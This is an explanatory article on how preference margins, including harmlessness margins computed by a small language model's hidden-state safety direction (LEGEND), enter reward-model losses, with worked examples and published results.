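# Fine-tuned language models as annotators of preference margins for reward-model training

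## What is a preference margin, and why have a language model label it?

A preference margin is a number that measures how much better one answer to a prompt is than another. Developers of chat models collect large numbers of human comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Most of these comparisons record only which answer is better, not by how much. People can label the margins, but a small language model can do it much more cheaply.

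Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasp nest under the roof. Answer A recommends a pest controller or, failing that, a shop-bought spray used at dusk in protective clothing. Answer B recommends knocking the nest down with a broom at midday, which will probably end in stings. Answer C recommends soaking the nest in petrol and lighting it. Almost anyone would prefer A to B and A to C, and simple preference labels would record both judgements the same way. They don't show that B is a painful mistake while C could burn the house down, or even that B is safer than C. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the central work on automatic harmlessness margins, starts from this gap. A third comparison, B over C, would settle the order of the answers but not the distances between them. Margins would supply those distances. On a scale from 0 to 1, A over B might get 0.3 and A over C might get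 1.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the models they train

A preference pair has a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen (the better) and one marked rejected (the worse). Some annotators provide more information, such as ratings on a five-point scale. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common practice is to discard the extra information and record only which answer was better.

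Researchers usually build a reward model out of a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, which depends on the token and the text before it. Researchers attach a small linear layer that turns the hidden state of the last token into one number, the score. The last token comes at the end of the prompt and answer, so its hidden state can reflect all of both. An annotator model (the language model that produces the labels) can also derive a margin from hidden states without computing a score.

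The standard training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength and takes the probability that a judge prefers one item to another as the first item's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, that probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

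The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Scores of 3 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one give a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss over all pairs is small. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss.

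This formula doesn't include the size of a preference, so it trains the reward model in the same way on both wasp pairs. When many people judge the same pair, Bradley-Terry scores can in principle recover distances, because a 60–40 split implies a small gap in scores and a 99–1 split implies a large one. But this measures how much people agree, not how bad the worse answer is. Nearly everyone would choose A in both wasp pairs, so extra votes would do little to distinguish the broom from the petrol.

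Developers use the trained reward model to get better answers from another model, called the policy model. In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer updates the policy model to produce answers that score higher. In best-of-n sampling, developers sample n answers from the policy model and keep the one with the highest score, leaving the policy model unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

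All of this requires a model that answers questions, but a base model, trained only on raw text, just continues the text it is given. When Lambert gives one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated facts and scraps of web text. Instruction tuning teaches the base model to respond by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Academic work often uses the Alpaca data, an open collection of 52,000 such examples. A model tuned on this data follows requests but has had no particular safety training. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) chose a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which is useful to anyone who needs examples of both.

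### Harmlessness and the two datasets

As a labelling criterion, harmlessness covers the damage an answer might do, not how well it serves the person who asked. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A clearly structured answer that complies in full is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is more harmless. There is no agreed definition beyond this, and the two datasets that recur throughout the work on harmlessness margins were built on different ones.

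The older of them is the harmless part of HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), which the AI developer Anthropic collected. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and others on the freelance platform Upwork. They picked workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. For the harmlessness data, the workers did "red teaming", trying to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that answer. The other answer was recorded as the "chosen" one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, hoping for diverse data.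 They collected about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, most of them between answers from models with 52 billion parameters.

The interface also let workers indicate how strong their preference was, so a rough human margin once existed for these pairs. Bai and colleagues used it only to drop comparisons at the weakest setting, and gave all the others equal weight in training.

For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read some 4,200 of this dataset's chosen answers by hand. Only 11.8% responded as one would hope, by refusing on safety grounds or explaining why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed and produced nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The prompts range from alphabet soup to violent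 crime, and the data has no label for severity. Chehbouni and colleagues count the equal weighting of all these cases among the dataset's defects. This seems a good argument for margins, though a large margin in this data doesn't mean the chosen answer is good, since it can separate a bad answer from a terrible one.

The second dataset, Safe-RLHF, comes from Peking University (PKU), and its labelling was more structured. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, judging harmlessness and helpfulness independently. In the first round the answers came from the Alpaca-tuned model described above, and in the next two from the successors that Dai and colleagues trained from it. Unlike HH-RLHF, this dataset has an absolute judgement of each answer as well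 as a relative one. But the absolute judgement is only safe or unsafe, so two answers can both be marked unsafe even when one is much more harmful.

Feng and colleagues use 12,254 training and 662 test pairs from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and 9,000 training and 1,000 test pairs from Safe-RLHF. The Safe-RLHF counts are easy to confuse with the size of a later PKU release, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has 166,800 preference comparisons, 19 harm categories and three severity levels. More than 28 annotators worked on it alongside an AI system. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, while severe harm typically affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response. Each answer gets its own severity level, so subtracting one answer's level from the other's would give a crude margin, but the margin would be zero for any two answers on the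 same level.

### Why not ask people?

For its Llama 2 models, Meta had human annotators mark how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, over more than a million comparisons (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Meta never released that dataset, as Feng and colleagues point out, so outside researchers who want margins have to make their own.

Cost is the usual objection to doing this by hand. To check their method, Feng and colleagues had three people grade 100 pairs from each of the two datasets, at about four hours and $40 per person, or 20 cents a pair. At that rate, grading all 21,254 of their training pairs once would cost around $4,250. Grading them three times and combining the results by a vote, as they did for their test sample, would cost nearly $13,000. That is a small sum for a company but might matter to a small university group. Grading Meta's 1.4 million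 comparisons even once would cost more than $280,000. But grading adds little work when the annotator is already reading both answers to compare them, so the cost argument is strongest for existing datasets, where someone would have to read every pair again.

The other objection is that people disagree about harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), the sibling project whose labelling procedure Safe-RLHF follows, reports that crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but on only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers on some 320 comparisons, a sample they suspected was unrepresentative. These two comparison figures measure agreement on which answer is better, not on how much better it is, but people who often disagree about the first probably disagree about the second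 too. Some of the disagreement must come from pairs that are close, since Touvron and colleagues saw higher agreement where the two answers were more distinct.

An annotator model applies the same procedure to every pair and can repeat it exactly, which usefully removes the variation between annotators. But harm is still a matter of judgement. The model applies whatever notion of harm it has picked up from its training data and set-up to the entire dataset, and consistent errors are harder to spot than scattered ones.

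### Grading a known preference, or deciding it

Language models can be used at two points in the labelling, and the literature does not always distinguish them. In one arrangement, humans have already marked which answer is better, and the annotator model only adds a margin. It receives the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and returns a number. LEGEND works this way, and every margin it assigns is positive, so it never reverses the human ordering.

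In the other arrangement, the annotator model gets two answers with no preference marked and decides which is better. Lambert attributes the growth of this practice to the price of human preference data. One of the prompts he reproduces instructs the model to compare two answers, give a brief explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Such a verdict need not include a margin. If the model instead scores each answer separately, the sign of the difference between the scores gives the decision and its size gives a margin.

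An annotator model that only grades the margin saves the cost of grading, but people must still be paid to compare the answers. A model that also decides which answer is better can replace that comparison too, but its mistakes are worse. Suppose the model misjudges the answers about the wasp nest. If it only grades, it may give A too large a margin over B, but the reward model still learns to put A first. If it also decides, it may mark B, the petrol answer, as chosen, and the reward model then learns to reward advice to start a fire.

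One weakness of grading is that it keeps every human error in the order of the answers. With agreement near 60%, a fair number of pairs in these datasets are probably in the wrong order by some reasonable standard, and a large margin on such a pair pushes the reward model harder in the wrong direction.

The two jobs also need different tests. The natural test for deciding is how often the model picks the same answer as people do, with 50% as the score for guessing. This does not work for grading, because the model is already given the winning answer. Its margins have to be compared with human grades of the same pairs, which are scarce. A model that picks the human favourite in 80% of pairs may still be unable to tell a slight preference from a strong one. And if an annotator model's margins improve a reward model when humans have supplied the order, that is not evidence that the annotator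 could have found the order by itself.

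## What does a margin change in reward-model training?

The usual way to use a margin is to subtract it from the difference in scores inside the Bradley-Terry loss. Touvron and colleagues introduced this for the Llama 2 reward models, and LEGEND's margins enter training the same way. With r_c for the score of the chosen answer, r_r for the score of the rejected one and m for the margin, the loss is

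$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

With m = 0, this is the plain loss. If m is positive, the chosen answer must score m points higher than the rejected one to get the loss that a tie would give without the margin.

Training moves the scores in small steps, and the slope of the loss decides how large each step is. If d is the gap r_c − r_r, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = -\sigma(m - d)$$

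The pair's gradient weight, σ(m − d), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly training pushes the pair's two scores apart. For a pair with a gap of 0.5 and no margin, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.974 and the weight is 0.622, so the push is about 65% stronger.

Suppose the reward model starts with a gap of 0.5 in both wasp-nest pairs. The plain loss gives both pairs a weight of 0.378. Adding a margin of 0.3 to the broom pair and 1 to the petrol pair raises the weights to 0.45 and 0.62, so training widens the gap between the pest controller and petrol answers faster than the gap between the pest controller and broom answers. The weights still differ once both gaps have reached 2, at 0.15 for the broom pair and 0.27 for the petrol pair.

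A larger margin m tends to produce a larger reward gap, but training does not force the final gap to equal m. When the gap equals m, the pair's gradient weight is still 0.5, and it approaches zero only as the gap grows well past m.

A margin also does very little for pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong, because their weight is already close to 1. If the rejected answer is 4 points ahead, a margin of 1 raises the weight only from 0.982 to 0.993. The weight increases most when the chosen answer leads by half the margin, as in the example above. So a margin mostly shifts training toward pairs that are nearly tied, or in the right order but too close together. This is a reason not to expect big gains in accuracy, which measures only how often the chosen answer scores higher.

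### The scale of the margins

The effect of a margin depends on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying the two wasp margins by ten, to 3 and 10, would give weights of 0.92 and 0.9999 at a gap of 0.5. Both weights would be close to their maximum of 1, and the distinction between broom and petrol would largely disappear until the gaps had grown by several points. Dividing the margins by ten would give weights of 0.385 and 0.401, hardly different from having no margin. An annotator model's raw output therefore usually needs rescaling before it is useful in this loss.

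Touvron and colleagues tried two margin scales. Their annotators rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The small scale turned these grades into margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large scale into 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both scales pushed the reward model's scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and the large scale did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues saw this as a reason to work on calibration, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of scores.

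### Other ways to put a grade into the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, took the margin out of the logarithm and multiplied the loss by it:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

They set m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. At a score gap of 0.5, the three weights are 0.378, 0.755 and 1.133. Only the ratios between the grades matter now, not the unit of the scores, because multiplying every m by the same number is much like changing the learning rate. But the weight can now exceed 1. If someone marks a pair the wrong way round and gives it the top grade, it pulls three times as hard in the wrong direction as it would with m = 1. Weighting pairs by an annotator's confidence uses the same formula, with the confidence in place of m.

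Another option is to turn the margin into a probability. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out that the plain loss implicitly sets the probability of preferring the chosen answer to 1, which a reward model can reach only with an infinite gap. They see this as an invitation to overfit. Their replacement sets a softer target for each pair:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m), \qquad L = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

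The constant γ controls how quickly the target approaches 1 as the margin grows, and it is tuned on validation accuracy. In the paper's example, a 9-point difference on a ten-point quality scale gives a target of 0.95, and a 3-point difference gives 0.7.

The weight is now p − σ(d), which reaches zero when the gap equals the target γm. If the gap overshoots the target, training pulls the two scores back together. A soft target always lowers a pair's weight relative to the plain loss, whereas subtracting a positive margin raises it. With γm = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the weight is 0.109, compared with 0.378 under the plain loss. Subtracting a margin of zero leaves the plain loss unchanged, but under MMPO a zero margin trains the model to give both answers the same score. Anyone who moves margins from one loss to the other has to allow for these differences.

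Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that subtraction, multiplication and an earlier kind of soft label with hand-set probabilities (such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65) all lack a mathematical model of how people assign grades. Without one, someone has to decide arbitrarily whether a strong preference counts double or triple, and decide again whenever the grading scale changes. They do not discuss MMPO, which seems less exposed to this criticism because it derives its probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model and has one constant to tune. But it still assumes that equal steps in the ratings correspond to equal steps in the scores.

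Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings. Each grade covers an interval of score gaps, and training learns the boundaries between the intervals, called thresholds, together with the reward model. If a grade covers the gaps from a to b, the probability that an annotator gives it to a pair with gap d is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)$$

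and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the annotator actually gave. Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. A pair with a gap of 0.5 then has a probability of 0.23 of being "slightly better" and 0.08 of being "much better". The corresponding losses are 1.47 and 2.58.

The top grade has no upper boundary, so its loss simplifies to −log σ(d − a). This is the margin loss with a learned threshold in place of a hand-set margin. Each grade below it has both a lower and an upper boundary, and its loss pulls the gap towards the middle of that interval, much as a soft target would. The method therefore combines features of the older losses and learns the thresholds from the data.

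Learning the thresholds brings back the problem of scale. Once every training pair falls in its proper interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together lowers the loss further, and Afsharrad and colleagues prove that training then has no finite solution. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

### Results with human grades

In the first published comparison, from 2023, Touvron and colleagues found that adding a margin improved accuracy slightly. On Meta's test set for helpfulness, accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. The gain was largest on pairs where one answer was rated "significantly better", with accuracy rising from 79.1% to 80.4% with small margins and 80.7% with large ones. On the closest pairs, large margins lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 54.3%.

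This comparison covered only the reward model for helpfulness. For the separate safety model, Touvron and colleagues report the effect of adding a loss term that teaches the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. It raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5% and the share of unsafe answers caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. When a harmlessness dataset has absolute labels, they may be at least as useful as margins.

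*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin term from the reward-model loss because the improvements diminished as the data grew. Meta still used the grades to filter out pairs with similar answers. As the Llama 2 chat models improved, Meta's annotators had given more and more pairs the lowest grade, for which both versions of the margin are zero, and this may partly explain the diminishing improvements.

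Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of the losses. Three to five annotators graded each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged to no preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training. They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same pairs, tuning the learning rate separately for each loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts in four categories, with a better and a worse answer for each prompt. They ran the comparison twice, once starting directly from the Llama model and once from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

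| Loss | From scratch: overall | From scratch: safety | From ratings model: overall | From ratings model: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Margin subtracted | 91.5 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Loss multiplied by grade | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Subtracting the margin did not improve overall accuracy from scratch and improved it very little from the better starting point, while multiplying the loss by it added about a point in both cases. On safety, subtracting the margin from scratch raised accuracy by 4.1 points, more than multiplication did, but losses in other categories, mainly reasoning, cancelled the gain. This safety gain is the most encouraging result here for harmlessness margins, but I wouldn't rely on it because it shrinks to 0.3 points from the better starting point.

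RewardBench's safety category compares refusals of unsafe requests with answers that comply, so it doesn't test whether a reward model can tell a bad answer from a much worse one.

Later work has not confirmed that multiplication is better than subtraction. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, then tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave twelve average scores for each loss. Multiplication beat subtraction in seven of the twelve, with a mean advantage of only 0.3 points.

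Ordinal regression did better. The version with symmetric thresholds, which treats a preference for the first answer as the mirror image of the same preference for the second, had the highest average in seven of the twelve cases. One of the three older losses came first in four cases, and another ordinal loss came first in the remaining one. The symmetric version beat the subtracted margin in nine cases, tied in one and lost in two, and scored 2.0 points higher on average. In the safety categories, its average lead was 4.5 points on RM-Bench but only 0.3 on RewardBench. These figures come from a single random seed, and individual results vary by several points in both directions, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

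That comparison omits the plain loss, which appears only in a separate analysis of one model's errors on RewardBench. The model made 433 mistakes when trained with the plain loss and 282 with symmetric ordinal regression. Afsharrad and colleagues also stress that the mistakes were milder with their method, as the wrong answer led by 0.5 points on average instead of 3.8. The fall in errors is substantial, but the smaller lead is less convincing. The penalty on thresholds also holds down the scores, and a model with a narrower range of scores will make smaller errors in points even if they are just as large relative to that range.

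Their more direct evidence comes from predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. They also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older losses, and these reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The older losses use grades in training, but the resulting scores evidently don't reproduce them very well.

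### Results with grades from large models

Feng and Qin had tried machine-made margins before LEGEND. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024), they had GPT-4 sort HH-RLHF pairs into four grades much like Meta's, and trained a reward model with the margin loss. Accuracy rose from 60.77% to 61.68% on the HH-RLHF test set, and from 64.26% to 65.56% on the GPT-4-annotated set.

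Another experiment in the same paper makes this gain harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues also tried a margin that needs no grades. It equals the average score gap in the current batch of training pairs and is subtracted only for pairs whose gap is below that average. On HH-RLHF, this raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the smallest of five reward models and by 0.3 to 0.9 points for the other four. This margin adds no outside information about how much better one answer is than another, so some of the benefit of GPT-4's grades may come simply from training the model harder to widen the gap on close pairs. Shuffling the grades among the pairs and retraining would be a good test of this.

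Kim and colleagues ran a similar control, though for DPO rather than a reward model. They used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated every answer from 1 to 10, and took the difference in ratings as the margin. On MT-bench, a chat test that GPT-4 also scores out of ten, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 with MMPO and 7.40 with ordinary DPO. Softening every target by the same amount gave 7.12. In that experiment, at least, the differences in margin between pairs mattered, and softening alone did not help.

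For reward models, MMPO raised the RewardBench average from 63.6 to 65.7 at 2 billion parameters and from 73.3 to 74.6 at 7 billion. Safety accuracy rose by 4.5 and 3.4 points, but reasoning fell by 6.1 points in the larger model. When Kim and colleagues used these reward models for best-of-n sampling, the plain reward models chose slightly better answers from 16 samples, but MMPO was ahead with 256, by 5.28 to 5.16 on MT-bench at the smaller size and 7.45 to 7.40 at the larger. These differences are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a reward model is more likely to score a bad answer far too highly when there are more samples, and soft targets discourage extreme scores.

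One can also use a margin to choose which pairs to train on. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from the same problem as Kim and colleagues, which is that the plain loss treats every label as certain. They show that the resulting error is smaller when the preference probabilities are high and similar across the dataset. To find such pairs, they train a reward model on all the data, then train a second one on only the pairs with the largest absolute score gaps under the first.

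They had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each to check what the small gaps meant. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest, so the labels on many close pairs are evidently little better than random.

Lin and colleagues then used the second reward model to train policy models, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the chosen ones in the test set. For a Llama 2 model, the win rate was 80.1% with all the data and 89.8% with the best 60% of it. A Mistral model's win rate rose from 64.3% to 75.0% with half the data, and a smaller OpenLLaMA model's from 64.8% to 69.9% with 40%. These results use the best setting for each model, picked after the fact, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Random subsets did much worse, even with their best settings picked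 the same way. The reward models' ordinary test accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that accuracy can fail to reflect differences that matter once reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores.

Filtering does not always help, however. Performance generally fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data, which they attributed to the remaining preferences being too simple. Kim and colleagues found that dropping close pairs helped DPO on noisy data from Reddit votes, raising the MT-bench score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08, but hurt it on UltraFeedback. MMPO, which keeps every pair, beat filtering on both datasets.

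### When a margin helps and when it does harm

A margin can help most when the pairs in a dataset differ widely in severity and the labels don't show it, as in the harmlessness data. It probably also matters more when data is scarce. Meta had over a million comparisons by the time its returns diminished, while LEGEND's training sets have around ten thousand. But Wang and colleagues also had fewer pairs than Meta and saw no overall gain from subtracting a margin, so a margin doesn't always help on smaller datasets.

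The effect of a margin depends largely on whether the large margins fall on pairs in the right order. The 61% agreement on harmlessness in *BeaverTails* would be expected if each crowdworker was right 73% of the time and their errors were independent. A similar error rate would put 30 of 100 pairs in the wrong order. If the pairs are so alike that the reward model gives them all the same gap, the plain loss settles on a gap of 0.85 in the right direction. In the worst case, the annotator model grades the 30 wrong pairs highest. If it gives them a margin of 3 and the others 0, the gap under the margin loss shrinks to 0.35 but stays in the right direction. If the loss is instead multiplied by 3 for the wrong pairs and by 1 for the others, the gap is −0.25, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

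Mistakes that change the grade but not which response is preferred are much less harmful, provided they are random. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved training labels up or down one grade, which never reverses a preference. When they did this to every label, the ordinal model averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. Replacing labels with random grades, which often reverses the preference, lowered the average to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced and to 75.7% when half were, though replacing a quarter made no difference on RM-Bench.

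The one-grade shifts, though described as "systematic", go up as often as down, so they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. An annotator model's mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose it gives a large margin whenever the rejected answer mentions petrol. The reward model can then learn to penalise the word itself, so an answer that warns against pouring petrol on a wasp nest would lose points.

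## How is a small model set up to label harmlessness margins?

LEGEND computes margins by simple arithmetic on the hidden states of a small Llama 2 model, which isn't trained to produce margins and doesn't write them out as text. Feng and colleagues first fine-tune the model and use it to find a direction in the space of hidden states along which answers become safer. They then give the model the question followed by each answer in a preference pair, and measure how far apart the two answers lie along that direction.

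### The assumption behind the method

In the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Llama 2 model, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers, and there is no reason to expect any single one of them to stand for safety. LEGEND instead assumes linear representation, which means that each feature of a text, such as its topic, tone or safety, has its own direction in the space of hidden states. A hidden state h is then a weighted sum of these directions,

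$$h = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n$$

where a_i is the direction for feature i and w_i is how strongly the text has that feature.

The assumption has some support. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness, toxicity and safety. Other researchers had already used a safety direction to steer models. One method, InferAligner, adds a multiple of this direction to a model's hidden states as it writes, to make the answer less harmful.

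A direction works for steering if a push along it makes answers safer. It can measure harmfulness only if answers also lie along it in order of how harmful they are and at sensible distances, with the petrol answer well beyond the broom answer.

The assumption may also hold better in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts are much less separated in languages with little training text than in English. That finding is about prompts, and LEGEND compares answers, but it is still a reason for caution about using LEGEND in other languages, since its data is only in English.

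### Why the annotator must lack safety training

To find the safety direction, Feng and colleagues need harmful and harmless answers to the same questions. A stock refusal works as the harmless answer to any harmful question. The harmful answers must come from a model that does what the question asks, so they fine-tune the 7B base version of Llama 2 (and, for comparison, the 13B one) on the Alpaca data, which teaches it to follow instructions but not to refuse.

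Meta's ready-made chat and base versions would both work less well. The chat version has had safety training and would refuse most of the questions, so most pairs would contrast one refusal with another. If it refused 90% of the time, the average difference between harmless and harmful answers would shrink to about a tenth, but the random variation between answers would remain. The base version has had no safety training, but it may continue the text instead of answering, so the resulting direction would partly separate refusals from irrelevant continuations.

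The Alpaca-tuned model is also an imperfect source of harmful answers, since the similar model behind Safe-RLHF gave some harmless ones. Feng and colleagues describe no step that removes harmless answers, so these presumably weaken the contrast too, though much less than a chat model's refusals would.

Only writing the harmful answers requires a model without safeguards. A second model, even one with safety training, could read the answers and supply the hidden states, but LEGEND uses the same model for both jobs. Feng and colleagues say that any model that follows instructions and has not learned to give safe responses could take its place.

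### Finding the safety direction

The harmful questions come from AdvBench, a public collection that researchers use to test whether they can get past a model's safety training. Many of the questions concern malicious software, disinformation or other illegal activities. Feng and colleagues report 500 questions, though the percentages in their breakdown by type of harm fit 520 exactly. For each question, the fine-tuned model writes the harmful answer, and the harmless answer comes from a refusal template such as "I cannot answer that".

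The annotator then reads each question twice, once with the harmless answer after it and once with the harmful one. Each time it computes a hidden state for the last token, written h(x, y) for a question x and an answer y. The safety direction s is the average difference over all N questions, scaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i, y_i^{\text{harmless}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\text{harmful}})\right], \qquad s = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

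Feng and colleagues call s the standard margin vector. All the hidden states come from the same layer, but the paper does not specify which one.

The difference within any one pair mostly reflects things other than harmlessness, which is why averaging is important. For example, one harmful answer may be a numbered list and the next a single paragraph. If these incidental differences vary independently from question to question, averaging over 500 pairs shrinks them by a factor of about 22 (the square root of 500), while any difference shared by all the pairs stays the same size. Using the same question on both sides of a pair also cancels much of what the hidden states encode about the question.

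However, averaging can't separate safety from anything else that distinguishes the harmless answers from the harmful ones. Here the harmless answers are all refusals with much the same wording, and they are probably shorter than the harmful ones, so the direction probably reflects length and phrasing as well as safety.

As a check, Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the AdvBench answers in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the dimensions in which the data vary most. With both the 7B and the 13B annotator, the harmful and harmless answers fell into two distinct regions, and the lines connecting each pair ran in roughly the same direction, so the average is evidently not a blend of conflicting directions. The plots are weaker evidence that the direction measures safety, because template refusals could cluster because of their wording alone.

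### Turning the direction into a margin

To label a preference pair, the annotator reads the prompt with the chosen answer y_c, then again with the rejected answer y_r. The raw margin μ is the projection of the difference between the two hidden states onto the safety direction:

$$\mu = \left(h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\right) \cdot s$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products.

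Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let the safety direction be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and take three preference pairs with the following differences between their hidden states:

| Difference (chosen minus rejected) | Length | Calculation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 | 2.2 |
| (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.4 |
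| (−1, 0.5) | 1.12 | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |

The differences (1, 2) and (2, −1) are equally long, so raw distance would give both pairs the same margin. But (1, 2) is only about 10 degrees from the safety direction, while (2, −1) is about 80 degrees from it. The two answers behind (2, −1) differ a lot, as a formal letter and a joke might, but hardly in safety. Raw distance is also never negative, so it could not show that the chosen answer lies on the less safe side of the rejected one in the pair with projection −0.2.

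In thousands of dimensions, answers can differ in many more irrelevant ways. If two answers differed in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, the projection would typically be only about 1/64 of the distance between them. When Feng and colleagues left the projection out, their reward models were less accurate on average.

Projection onto s isolates safety only if the directions of the other features are perpendicular to s. Otherwise, differences in those features also affect the margin. Suppose the direction for length has a dot product of 0.2 with s. A pair that differs by 1 in safety and by 3 in length then gets a projection of 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. A pair of equally long answers that differ by 1.5 in safety gets 1.5, so the pair with the smaller difference in safety gets the larger margin.

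The projection of a difference equals the difference between the two projections, so LEGEND in effect gives each answer its own safety score, h · s, and subtracts one from the other. A reward model also scores an answer by applying a linear layer to the hidden state of the last token. Reward-model training fits that layer to human preferences, usually adjusting the rest of the network too, while LEGEND takes it from the average over the AdvBench answers. In principle, LEGEND's scores could also decide which answer is safer, but LEGEND uses the human label for that.

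### Sorting the margins into ten levels

The raw projections are in the units of the hidden states, which makes them awkward to subtract from a difference in reward scores. LEGEND therefore sorts all the pairs in a dataset by their projections and divides them into ten equal groups (equal-frequency binning). According to the paper, the pairs in the lowest tenth get a margin of 0.1, those in the next tenth get 0.2, and so on up to 1. For the 9,000 training pairs from Safe-RLHF, that puts 900 pairs at each level.

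Feng and colleagues use binning because linear representation holds only approximately, so small differences between projections may be noise. Binning also keeps the margins in a range similar to that of Meta's small scale and prevents a few extreme projections from dominating training.

Binning turns the margin into a rank, which loses some of the information about distance that margins were meant to add. With three bins instead of ten, the three pairs in the table would get margins of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. These are evenly spaced, although 2.2 is three times as far from 0.4 as 0.4 is from −0.2. A margin of 1 in LEGEND's data means that a pair is in the top tenth of its dataset, whether the rejected answers there recommend arson or are merely rude.

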